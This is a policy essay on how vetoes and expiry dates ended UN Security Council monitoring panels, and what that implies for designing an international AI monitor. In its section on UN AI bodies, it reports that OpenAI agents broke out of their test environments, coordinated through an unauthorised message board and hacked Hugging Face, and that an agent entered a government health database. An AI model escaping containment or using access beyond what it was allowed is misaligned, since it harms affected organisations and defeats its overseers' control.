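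The choice of years is a bigger obstacle to blaming the increase on the panel's closure. The panel kept working for more than four years after 2019, so some or all of the increase could have come before it closed. Comparing 2023 with 2025 would be more informative, but trade was still recovering from the pandemic during that period. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) reports that trade between China and North Korea returned to pre-pandemic levels in late 2025 and reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years. Much of that trade is presumably legal, but more legal trade also means more ships in port and more traffic in which to hide illegal cargo.

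The arms trade fits the timing even less well. It began by September 2023, about seven months before the veto, and the panel was already investigating it. The trade probably led Russia to close the panel, rather than the other way around. By the panel's estimate, North Korea's oil imports had also exceeded the UN limit for years before the closure.

Since then Russia has given North Korea reasons to evade sanctions that have little to do with monitoring. Russia needs ammunition, soldiers and factory workers for its war, and can pay with oil and military technology. In June 2024 the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty. Russia's new trade may also help North Korea export coal, since the South Korean service suspects that exporters forge documents to pass the coal off as Russian. All of this would probably have happened even if the panel had survived, because Russia and North Korea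 were willing to acknowledge even the deployment of troops.

The closure is more likely to have mattered where private companies had relied on the panel's reports. A state that buys shells from another state does not need a bank's approval, but a shipowner usually needs insurance, a flag and a port that will admit the ship. If losing the panel made evasion easier, foreign ports should have admitted sanctioned ships more often. The rise from four visits to as many as 25 is the best sign of this so far, though the numbers are small and also start from 2019.

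Evasion has therefore probably grown. The panel's closure probably helped some of the shipping trade, but Russia's demand for weapons and labour better explains the largest violations. It is hard to measure how much the closure contributed, partly because it also interrupted the data. The panel tracked oil deliveries and cryptocurrency thefts from one report to the next, while the MSMT has chosen a new subject each time.

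## How long other Security Council monitoring bodies lasted

The Security Council began sending outside experts to monitor its sanctions in the 1990s, because diplomats in New York struggled to tell whether anyone was obeying them. Kapoor traces the model to a 1995 commission on arms reaching Rwanda and to two panels on Angola that later merged. In 1999 Robert Fowler, who chaired the Angola committee, saw that nobody was enforcing the sanctions on the rebel group UNITA and recommended appointing experts to trace its weapons, fuel, diamonds and money. In their March 2000 report, the experts named private companies and sitting heads of state. The Council soon set up similar panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia.

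### Counting the closures

The count below of how such bodies ended draws on two UN lists. *Sanctions and Other Committees* describes each sanctions committee and its experts, and *Terminated Sanctions* gives the decision that ended each set of sanctions. The count includes every group of experts that served a sanctions committee in 2000 or later, plus the JIM and the weapons inspectors in Iraq. A body that the Council renamed or rebuilt for the same country counts once. For most agreed closures, the date given is when the sanctions ended, so some experts may have finished earlier.

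The count leaves out criminal inquiries, such as the commission on the 2005 bombing in Beirut, and bodies that oversee general duties on terrorism and weapons proliferation.

| Outcome | Bodies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by agreement | Angola (2002), Iraq (2007), Sierra Leone (2010), Iran's first panel (2016), Côte d'Ivoire (2016), Liberia (2016) | 6 |
| Closed after a Russian veto | JIM (2017), Mali (2023), North Korea (2024) | 3 |
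| Disputed from the start, never staffed | Iran's second panel (2025 to 2026) | 1 |
| No record of closure | Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen, and the team covering Islamic State, Al-Qaida and the Taliban | 9 |

The last row is the least certain. Kapoor lists eight of the nine bodies as active in June 2024 and omits Haiti's panel, which the Council had requested in 2022. The UN does not list any of the nine bodies' sanctions as terminated. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Sanctions* also records a report from the Islamic State, Al-Qaida and Taliban team in December 2025. Nine is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but sanctions can stay in force after the panel monitoring them ends, as North Korea's did.

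Leaving aside Iran's second panel, Russian vetoes ended three of the nine bodies that have closed. The Council agreed to close the other six, all before June 2016, and all three vetoes came later. The closest the Council has come to an agreed closure since then was in 2018, when it lifted its sanctions on Eritrea. It ended the monitoring group for Somalia and Eritrea and replaced it the same day with a panel for Somalia alone (United Nations, 2018).

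Most of the agreed closures followed a change in the country concerned or a settlement with it. For Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire, for example, the Council dissolved each expert group in the same resolution that ended the country's sanctions. In the three vetoed cases, most Council members thought there was still something to investigate.

Most renewals pass. If each country panel needed one renewal a year, which is roughly right although terms varied, the panels on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Libya, the Central African Republic, Yemen and South Sudan would together have been renewed about 80 times by mid-2024. The panels on North Korea and Mali would add nearly 20 more renewals. Two attempts at renewal failed, or about 2 per cent.

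Even a 2 per cent risk of closure at each annual renewal would give a body about a one in four chance of closing early over 15 renewals. But the average is a poor guide to any particular body, because Russia used its vetoes against investigators whose findings embarrassed Russia or a close partner. The risk is probably much lower for a panel whose findings never do this, and much higher for one whose findings regularly do.

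Even monitoring bodies that survive cannot always work freely. Kapoor notes that permanent members have tried to delay reports that accused them or their partners, including reports on Sudan that angered China in 2010 and Russia in 2016. Members have also used the committees' consensus rule to block appointments indefinitely. States without a seat on the Council have fewer ways to interfere. In 2012, experts accused Rwanda of breaking the arms embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rwanda could not stop them from publishing, and several donors suspended aid.

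### Iraq and the reverse veto

The weapons inspectors in Iraq had a mandate with no expiry date. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq had eliminated its weapons of mass destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear side.

Each permanent member therefore had a reverse veto, meaning it could stop the Council from ending an open-ended measure. In the 1993 article that described this power, David Caron concluded that a Council resolution does not lapse by itself when circumstances change. Galbraith adds that a reverse veto is most useful to a member that also controls how the measure works in practice.

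In Iraq, the reverse veto mostly benefited the United States. The US reverse veto kept the sanctions strict and protected the Gulf War resolutions from repeal, and the US government later cited those resolutions as a legal basis for invading Iraq in 2003. A reverse veto preserves whatever the Council last agreed, including powers that other members may come to regret granting, so it is not a neutral way to protect investigators.

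A Security Council mandate also did not guarantee inspectors access. A United Nations chronology shows how Iraq obstructed UNSCOM while its mandate was in force. In December 1997 Iraq declared a category of "Presidential and Sovereign" sites off limits. The next month it stopped cooperating with one inspection team, saying too many of the team's members were American or British. The Council called Iraq's conduct unacceptable, but Iraq still refused access to eight presidential sites.

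In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General went to Baghdad and negotiated special procedures for those sites. Inspectors had entered all eight by 4 April, and in May the Council welcomed the improvement. But on 5 August Iraq's leaders said they would end cooperation until the Council lifted its oil embargo, a demand that China and Russia supported, according to EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes*. Iraq also wanted the Council to reorganise UNSCOM and move it to Geneva or Vienna. UNSCOM and the IAEA left Iraq on 16 December, according to the United Nations' *Asia and the Pacific*, and the United States and the United Kingdom then took military action.

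A year later the Council voted 11 to none, with four abstentions, to replace UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) reports that UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's assets, liabilities and archives. But UNMOVIC had no inspectors in Iraq until 27 November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM had left.

UNMOVIC then worked fast. By 17 March 2003 it had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 sites that nobody had inspected before, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). It found a small number of undeclared empty chemical warheads but no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes. Its speed is the best argument for a mandate without an expiry date, because the UN already had an organisation, a roster of experts and years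 of files when Iraq finally let inspectors in. If the mandate had lapsed in 1998, the Council would have had to negotiate all of this again.

The findings did not prevent the war. The UN withdrew the inspectors in March 2003, just before the invasion, and the occupying powers searched for weapons themselves. Yet UNMOVIC's mandate lasted another four years. In 2005, 2006 and 2007, Iraq's new government asked the Council to end it. The Council did so on 29 June 2007, with 14 votes in favour and Russia abstaining.

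Russia's representative said he had abstained because UNMOVIC had never certified that the case should be closed. UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that it would have to accept a "residue of uncertainty". Russia could instead have insisted on a certificate and used its own reverse veto to keep the body open.

UN weapons inspectors therefore had a mandate for about 16 years but could work inside Iraq for only about eight, with interruptions. UNMOVIC made some use of the extra years by compiling a detailed history of Iraq's weapons programmes and the lessons of inspecting them. Still, an expiry date might have made the Council ask sooner what UNMOVIC was for.

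### Mali, August 2023

In Mali, the sanctions and the experts' mandate had expiry dates, so a single vote could end both. The Council imposed a travel ban and asset freeze in 2017, at the Malian government's request, to pressure anyone obstructing a 2015 peace agreement with armed groups in the north. It applied the measures to only eight people.

Relations changed after soldiers took power in Mali and the country brought in personnel from the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company. In June 2022 Mali revoked the experts' visas, and the panel could not visit for more than a year. In its final report, dated 3 August 2023, the panel nevertheless accused Malian forces, local militias and foreign security personnel, presumably from Wagner, of sexual violence during joint operations. The panel thought these acts appeared systematic (Security Council Report, *Mali*, 2023).

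On 16 August Mali asked the Council to end the sanctions. It said the reasons for them no longer existed and accused the panel of "hostile, biased reports". France and the United Arab Emirates, which were drafting the renewal, kept their text short to reduce disagreement. Several members wanted the text to call for the panel to have access to Mali, but the drafters left this out. The United Arab Emirates suggested changes to the length of the mandate and the number of experts, but could not get members to agree.

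The Council voted on 30 August. The United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure* reports that 13 members supported the renewal, Russia opposed it and China abstained. Russia then proposed its own draft, which would have kept the sanctions for one final year but dissolved the panel immediately. Only Russia voted for it, while Japan voted against and the other 13 members abstained. The sanctions expired the next day, so the panel had nothing left to monitor.

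The US representative said Russia wanted to suppress the truth about Wagner's actions. Russia's representative said there was no point in imposing guardianship on Mali, and that keeping the panel over the government's objections would harm the peace process. Mali's objections were genuine, and a panel was less useful if it could not enter the country.

But Russia's draft fits this explanation poorly. Mali had asked the Council to lift the sanctions, and Russia proposed to keep them for another year. Russia's representative explained this as a concession to African members, who wanted the sanctions to continue. But the three African members of the Council, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, had just voted to keep the panel too. Russia refused to compromise only on the panel, which had reported on Wagner.

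In Mali, Russia offered to keep the sanctions if the experts monitoring them were removed. Seven months later it took almost the opposite position on North Korea, offering to keep the experts if the sanctions were given an expiry date. Russia had no consistent view on whether sanctions need monitoring, and each offer would have removed the part of the arrangement that troubled it more.

The second vote also shows how much the expiry date mattered. If the panel's mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes for a resolution like its own draft to close the panel. That draft won one vote, although it was an imperfect test because it also dealt with the sanctions. With an open-ended mandate, the panel would almost certainly have survived, though still without visas.

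### Iran and the restored sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contains the Council's boldest attempt to get around the veto. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The United States and its European partners worried about what would happen if Iran later broke its promises, since they could not be sure that the Council would agree to new sanctions. The negotiators, who included Russia and China, therefore wrote a procedure into resolution 2231 that became known as snapback. Galbraith explains how it works:

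1. A state that belongs to the deal notifies the Council of something it believes to be a serious failure to keep the commitments.
2. The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it passes nothing, its six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again, as they did before the deal.

Under this procedure, sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wants them back can veto that resolution. The test is also easy to meet, because it depends on what the complaining state believes. Under the deal, that state was supposed to go through a dispute procedure first, which brought the minimum wait to about 65 days.

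France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in August 2025, before it was due to expire on 18 October. On 26 September the Council rejected a proposal by Russia and China to extend the relief for six months, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York).

#### Two versions of the law

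Russia and China do not accept that this happened. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), they argue that the three European states had no standing to use the procedure and did not follow it properly. In their view, resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, all the sanctions ended permanently, and Iran's nuclear programme left the Council's agenda. Russia's representative told the Council in March 2026 that the old resolutions had lost their force in 2015, according to a UN transcript.

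The argument about expiry adds little, because Resolution 2231 was to expire in October 2025 only if nobody had used the snapback procedure by then. The dispute therefore depends on whether the European states used it validly. Their claim looks stronger on the text, which requires only that a participating state believe there has been a serious failure. But no court automatically settles such disputes for the Council, so Russia and China can go on rejecting the result whichever reading is better.

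#### A committee that did not meet

The return of the sanctions also revived, at least formally, the 1737 Committee that oversees them and the committee's panel of experts. Russia and China could no longer stop the sanctions, but because the committee works by consensus, they could block almost everything it was supposed to do.

In March 2026 the United States held the Council's presidency and tried to resume the committee's regular briefings. Russia and China blocked the Council's monthly programme of work and the committee's draft report. The United States called a meeting about the committee anyway. Russia demanded a procedural vote on the agenda and lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. This allowed the majority to hold the meeting, but it still could not make the committee function.

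Colombia tried again in June. Its draft report covered the period since late September 2025, during which the committee had not met. The UN Secretariat had proposed eight experts for the panel, but the committee had not approved any of them or a US proposal to update the sanctions list. Russia and China rejected this report too, so the Council held a briefing with no report and no briefer. Britain's representative said that six resolutions were back in force, according to a UN transcript.

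The process for exempting money from the asset freeze did work. The committee received 13 requests and objected to none of them, though each time Russia and China wrote to say they did not recognise the committee. Exemptions loosen the sanctions, so neither country had much reason to block them.

This dispute left the North Korea committee without a chair. In August, according to Massoud, the ten elected members and the five countries due to join them in 2027 issued a joint statement expressing alarm about the deadlock.

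By 10 September 2026 the committee still had no chair and the panel had no members, as The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported. The day before, the IAEA's board had voted to refer Iran to the Council. Britain's representative said Iran had kept the agency's inspectors away from its nuclear sites since June 2025. The Europeans considered the sanctions to have been back in force for almost a year, but Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that his country would not allow them to return under any circumstances.

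The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports that the panel, unlike the committee, has a fixed term, and that diplomats feared Russia and China would veto its renewal in a vote expected on 17 September. According to Nichols, Russia and China ended the panel's mandate that month, before any expert had started work.

Snapback had restored the old arrangements as they stood, including the panel's fixed term. The 2015 negotiators had therefore protected the sanctions against a future veto, but not the panel that would monitor them. They could have given a restored panel an open-ended mandate, but this would have made little practical difference in 2026, because the committee had not approved anyone to serve on the panel.

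### What an open-ended mandate can protect

An open-ended mandate protects a body's legal existence. Such a mandate would probably have kept the experts on Mali and North Korea in their jobs, and in Iraq it kept an organisation ready until access returned.

Access depends on whoever controls the territory. Iraq shut inspectors out under an open-ended mandate, and Mali did the same under an annual one. The Council can threaten penalties for a refusal, but its members have to agree on them, and in 1998 two permanent members sympathised with Iraq's main demand. Investigators who can work from satellite images, shipping records or interviews abroad depend less on access than those who have to take samples.

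If a committee must approve each expert unanimously, a member that cannot abolish a panel can still leave it empty by blocking appointments. The founding resolution could let the Secretary-General appoint experts without the committee's consent. It could also require reports to be published on a set date unless the Council decides otherwise, which would extend the reverse veto from the panel's mandate to its reports. Permanent members would see that these clauses limit their power to obstruct a panel, so the clauses would be hard to negotiate.

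Funding is easier to arrange in advance, but only in unusual circumstances. UNMOVIC had its own account, funded by Iraq's oil sales under the sanctions, and the account still held unspent money in 2007. Panels of experts have no such source and rely on the UN Secretariat for administrative support. Kapoor reports that the growing number of panels has strained the Secretariat's capacity. Even with a permanent mandate, an underfunded body could slowly decline without a veto.

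Recognition is the hardest thing to secure through drafting. Russia and China negotiated the snapback procedure and still rejected its outcome when it went against them. A rule that lets some members act over a permanent member's objection can settle the law in the majority's view, but it cannot make the objector cooperate. Annual renewal makes it easy for a hostile member to close a body, but bypassing that member's consent gives it a reason to treat the body as illegitimate.

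A long fixed term is a possible compromise. In 2022 the Council gave a ten-year extension to the committee that oversees national controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons materials, with reviews in 2027 and 2032. A term that long gives staff some security and still lets members with doubts leave eventually. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because that committee mostly deals with whether states have adopted adequate controls, and members may be less willing to give such a long term to investigators who could name them.

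## What the two closures imply for AI monitoring

As of December 2026, no Security Council body monitors AI. The Council held its first meeting on the subject in July 2023, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Members have since held several more debates and heard from company executives, but they have not created a panel, committee or inspectorate to check compliance with AI rules.

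### The UN's AI bodies

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* recounts. These are the UN's main AI bodies. The Panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue is a forum for governments. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so Russia could not close either the way it closed the JIM. But neither can enter a data centre or demand a company's records.

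In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Scientific Panel described the incident in detail that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A UN body can therefore examine the conduct of an American company's systems without a Council mandate. It helped that Hugging Face was willing to share information. Its own timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). A monitor would matter most in cases where nobody volunteers such information.

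### What the permanent members want

The United States is the main obstacle to a new Council body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that his government would "totally reject" efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). That same month he brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

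China is more open to a UN role. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI should remain "a shared asset for all humanity", and China called for public oversight of technology companies, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

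Two months later Fu again supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. None of these statements commits China to admitting inspectors to its data centres, and a government can hold both views and still regard an inspection as interference.

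Russia would rather the Council not take up AI. The Stimson Center's review of the 2025 debate describes Russia's long-standing view that the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere, for example in the expert group on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Russia's deputy representative said that states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. Consensus would let every participating government block decisions, as the five permanent members can in the Council.

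France has been the most active of the five permanent members. It used its presidency to call the meeting of 23 September 2026, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) by citing the summer's incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about all of them. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Barrot calls the meeting the first step in an irreversible effort at regulation, which is optimistic given that the JIM also began with the support of all five permanent members.

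The United States would probably veto a resolution creating an AI monitor today, so the question of renewal would not arise. But US policy could change, perhaps after a serious accident. Security Council members would then be negotiating in a hurry, and an expiry date is one of the easiest concessions to offer a doubtful permanent member. It is therefore worth considering before then whether the monitor's mandate should expire.

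### Guterres's call and the published proposals

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He made the request at an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

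He repeated the call in the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and named the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as ways to build cooperation. His plan therefore relies on the Assembly's bodies, although he presented it in the Council. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

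In September, Guterres had given the main reason for verification when he said that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A government that slows its own companies wants to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and it is unlikely to take their word for it.

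The experts and executives who spoke to the Council on 23 September offered more specific ideas, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states assess the most capable models and verify each other's commitments.
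- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for secure channels through which governments and experts could share threats.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did.

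Xinhua's summary includes no statement from any of the four about the veto or about who would run Amodei's verification system. A reporting channel can work without settling either question, because its members only have to pass on information. A verifier will eventually have to tell one government that another has broken its word. If it needed the Council's consent every year, the accused government might be able to end the verifier's work.

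*Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, gives the Council a more definite role. It recommends regular briefings on AI and more use of existing expert bodies to monitor violations that involve technology. It also recommends that the Council clarify when AI creates a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, a finding that allows the Council to take coercive measures. The report does not propose a dedicated AI body, because creating one would need "a degree of consensus among the permanent members that does not currently exist", which is as close as it comes to discussing the veto.

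This plan is realistic for the next few years because it needs no new institution, but it would not produce a monitor for the most advanced AI. The Council's country panels cover places such as Libya, South Sudan and Yemen, none of which is a leading AI developer. Their experts could report that an armed group had used AI to choose targets, but they have no mandate to inspect an American or Chinese data centre. The plan would also attach AI monitoring to panels, most of which the Council must vote to renew every year.

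### An inspection panel and its first renewal

Suppose that the United States changes its mind after an accident. The Council orders every state to declare its largest data centres and to give notice before trying to train an AI system above an agreed size. It creates a panel of experts with a one-year mandate to check the declarations. The timetable in this example roughly follows the JIM's.

The panel spends its first months recruiting. It then compares the declarations with satellite images, electricity use and chip sales, and visits some of the sites. In the tenth month it finds that a data centre in a permanent member's territory has used far more electricity than its declared work should need. The government lets inspectors into one part of the site and keeps them out of the rest, citing national security. The panel reports reasonable grounds to believe that the operator trained an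 undeclared system above the limit, with the government's knowledge.

The evidence has the same sort of gap as the North Korea panel's evidence on the *Angara*, where nobody had seen inside the containers. The accused government could fairly point out that electricity use shows that the chips were busy but not what they were computing, and that the same chips can train a new model or serve the users of an old one. It could also object that some inspectors came from rival states and might take trade secrets home, a worry that would carry more weight in a data centre than it did at a bomb crater.

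With two months left in the mandate, the accused government could ask for a second look at the finding, as Russia did over Sarmin, or ask for a committee to approve each report before publication, as China did in 2024. It could offer to keep the panel if the duty to declare data centres also had an expiry date. If the other members refused, it would vote against renewal, and the panel would end even with 14 votes in favour. The Charter's abstention rule would probably not prevent this, since the panel would most likely be based on Chapter VII.

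The duty to declare would survive, like the sanctions on North Korea, but nobody would check the declarations. This could do more damage than the loss of the North Korea panel did. Few states badly wanted to trade with North Korea and were held back only by the panel. But each major AI developer would know that nobody was checking its competitors' declarations. It might reasonably stop trusting them, and might then stop declaring accurately itself.

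The panel could avoid this by delaying its report until after the vote, or by wording the finding so softly that nobody objected. It would be under pressure to do so well before any veto. In 2023 China could use the North Korea panel's coming renewal to have its coordinator replaced. A monitor may be renewed many times partly because it reports less than it knows, so how long it lasts is an imperfect measure of how well it is working.

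### How a small yearly risk accumulates

If a body has the same probability *p* of failing at each renewal, its chance of surviving *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With annual renewals and a 5 per cent chance of failure at each, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Risk at each renewal | Survives 5 renewals | Survives 10 | Survives 20 |
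|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If each of the five permanent members independently had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing the renewal, the combined risk would be about 4.9 per cent, so a yearly risk of 5 per cent does not require a particularly hostile Council.

This calculation assumes a constant risk, which is a weak assumption because the vetoes have followed embarrassing findings. A more realistic illustration would set the risk at 2 per cent in ordinary years and 50 per cent in a year when the panel has just accused a permanent member. With one such year in ten, the panel's chance of surviving all ten renewals is about 42 per cent; with two, about 21 per cent. The 50 per cent is a guess, but almost any large figure would affect the result more than the exact risk in ordinary years.

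The Security Council renewed the JIM's mandate once after the JIM first blamed the Syrian government, and renewed the North Korea panel's in the same month that the panel published its first brief passage on arms for Russia. Russia vetoed the next renewal in both cases. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an AI panel's survival would depend mostly on how soon it made a serious finding against a permanent member, and that it might then have only a year or two left.

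### Where the analogy is weak

Syria and North Korea had no veto and depended on Russia's, but the states with the most to lose from AI inspections could use their own. The United States and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, are the two dominant players in AI development, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The North Korea panel worked for more than 13 years before its reports touched on Russian arms purchases, whereas an AI panel would have to inspect permanent members from the start. In this respect, the two closures probably make Council-backed AI monitoring look safer from a veto than it would be.

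On the other hand, the first target of an AI finding might be a company, whereas the JIM accused the Syrian government itself of an atrocity. A finding that an American laboratory had hidden a dangerous incident would embarrass the US government less, and some officials might welcome the information. This would protect the panel less if the government identified closely with its leading companies, and would offer little protection if the company's system was doing military work.

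#### The cost of a gap

After the JIM closed, nearly 29 months passed before the OPCW's new team published its first findings. After the North Korea panel closed, the gap was 13 months. Either delay would be long for AI monitoring. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face took five days, and a model that worries inspectors may have several successors within a year.

AI evidence may also be easier to lose. The chlorine cylinder from Kafr Zita still held useful traces years after the attack, but a company can delete the logs of a training run in minutes. Delangue's proposal for sharing agents' full records would help, since copies held elsewhere could outlast both the company's files and the monitor's mandate.

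Some parts of AI change more slowly. A large data centre takes a long time to build, uses a lot of power and is hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors returning after two years could still count the buildings and many of the chips inside them, but they would find it much harder to work out which models those chips had trained.

#### Refusing access and leaving

A permanent member can avoid inspection without using its veto. It can refuse to let inspectors in, as Iraq did even though their mandate had no expiry date. If a treaty created the monitor, the state could decline to join, or withdraw where the treaty allowed it. Governments would still have these options if the veto were abolished, so the veto may not be the weakest point.

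I would be wrong, though, to treat the options as equivalent.

A monitor that is refused access can still report the refusal, and other governments can draw their own conclusions, but a veto removes the monitor. The difference is greatest for work that needs no permission, such as studying satellite images, power use and chip sales, where the veto could well be the weakest point. Refusal would be the bigger problem for inspecting the models themselves, which requires access to a company's computers.

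#### Shared interests

Altman told the Council that rivals had sometimes cooperated for the collective good when faced with a powerful new technology. There is some evidence that this could happen with AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China made while taking opposite positions in the Council.

Reciprocity is the best reason to expect an AI panel to last longer than the JIM. Russia lost little information it wanted when it closed the JIM or the North Korea panel. If the US or China closed an AI panel, it would lose the inspections in the other country. Each might tolerate some embarrassing findings about itself to keep receiving findings about the other. This would work less well if either could learn nearly as much from its own intelligence services, or if it cared more about hiding something than about learning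 from the inspections.

It also would not restrain a permanent member that gained little from the inspections. Russia could threaten to veto the panel's renewal to win a concession on another subject. Council disputes do spill over in this way. The dispute over Iran, for example, delayed the choice of a chair for the North Korea committee. The JIM was also founded on a shared interest, and that did not stop Russia from vetoing its renewal.

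### Four designs

Each of the following designs avoids a yearly renewal vote in the Council, or limits the damage when one fails.

| Design | What it would keep after a veto | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Council body with no expiry date | The body, its staff and its files | A permanent member at the founding vote; an inspected state that refuses access; a committee member that blocks appointments |
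| Treaty body with majority voting | Inspections, findings and evidence | A state that stays out, leaves or refuses access; a majority that cuts the budget |
| Automatic restoration of measures | The legal duty to apply penalties | States that refuse to recognise or enforce the penalties |
| Coalition of states | Reports based on the members' own information | The members themselves; outsiders can deny access |

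#### No expiry date

An open-ended mandate would have saved the panel in the worked example, because there would have been no renewal to veto. It would also have kept an organisation ready if the government refused access for a time, as in Iraq.

Under this design, a permanent member could also veto any update to the rules, which is a bigger problem for AI because rules about it will go out of date quickly. If developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with a tenth of the computing power, a limit based on the size of a training run will no longer cover them. The founding resolution could let the Secretary-General or a technical body adjust such limits, and could require a regular review that left the panel in place if members disagreed. A ten-year term, like the one the Council gave its committee on weapons materials in 2022, might be easier to negotiate.

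Even so, neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept inspectors it could not remove alone. The Iraqi precedent involved a defeated state with no veto.

#### A treaty body

The best evidence for any of the four designs comes from the OPCW, whose members voted to resume identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria despite Russia's opposition. An AI treaty body with similar voting rules could keep inspecting after a veto in the Security Council. It could still refer serious breaches to the Council, as the IAEA's board referred Iran in September 2026. A permanent member could then veto penalties, but that veto would not close the inspectorate.

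The main difficulty is that AI had no treaty in 2026 comparable to the chemical weapons treaty, which had been in force for more than 20 years and included nearly every state when its members voted in 2018. States would have to negotiate an AI treaty knowing what majority voting had allowed in that case, and the United States and China might refuse to join for that reason. A treaty without them would open few of the most important data centres to inspection.

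Penalties would also be modest. The OPCW's members could suspend Syria's vote, but this did Syria little harm. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of processors for countries that lack computing power. An AI treaty could make access to these pools depend on compliance, so that violators would risk losing something more valuable than a vote. That might influence many smaller states, but would hardly influence the two with the most processors.

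#### Automatic restoration

Members could borrow the snapback procedure from the Iran nuclear deal. They would agree in advance on penalties for a breach, such as limits on chip sales. Once a state triggered the penalties, they would take effect unless the Council voted to stop them, so an accused permanent member could not veto them.

This is the least promising of the four for monitoring. The restored Iran sanctions never had a working panel, and nobody can learn from penalties alone whether a data centre is complying. The Iran procedure also never had to work against a permanent member, and few governments would be willing or able to enforce chip restrictions against the United States or China. If one state's belief that another had broken the rules were enough to trigger the procedure, a government could also abuse it to hold back a competitor.

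A smaller version makes more sense. The founding resolution could require the UN to publish the panel's remaining findings and transfer its files to a body outside the Council if the panel's mandate lapsed. This would not restore any penalties, and it would need little cooperation from the accused state. It would also reduce the benefit of vetoing a renewal just before an unwelcome report.

#### A coalition

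A group of willing states could start monitoring AI without a Council vote or a universal treaty. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance developing at three levels: the US–China deal, UN processes, and coalitions of like-minded states. The North Korea team shows that such a coalition can publish detailed findings and that no outside government can close it.

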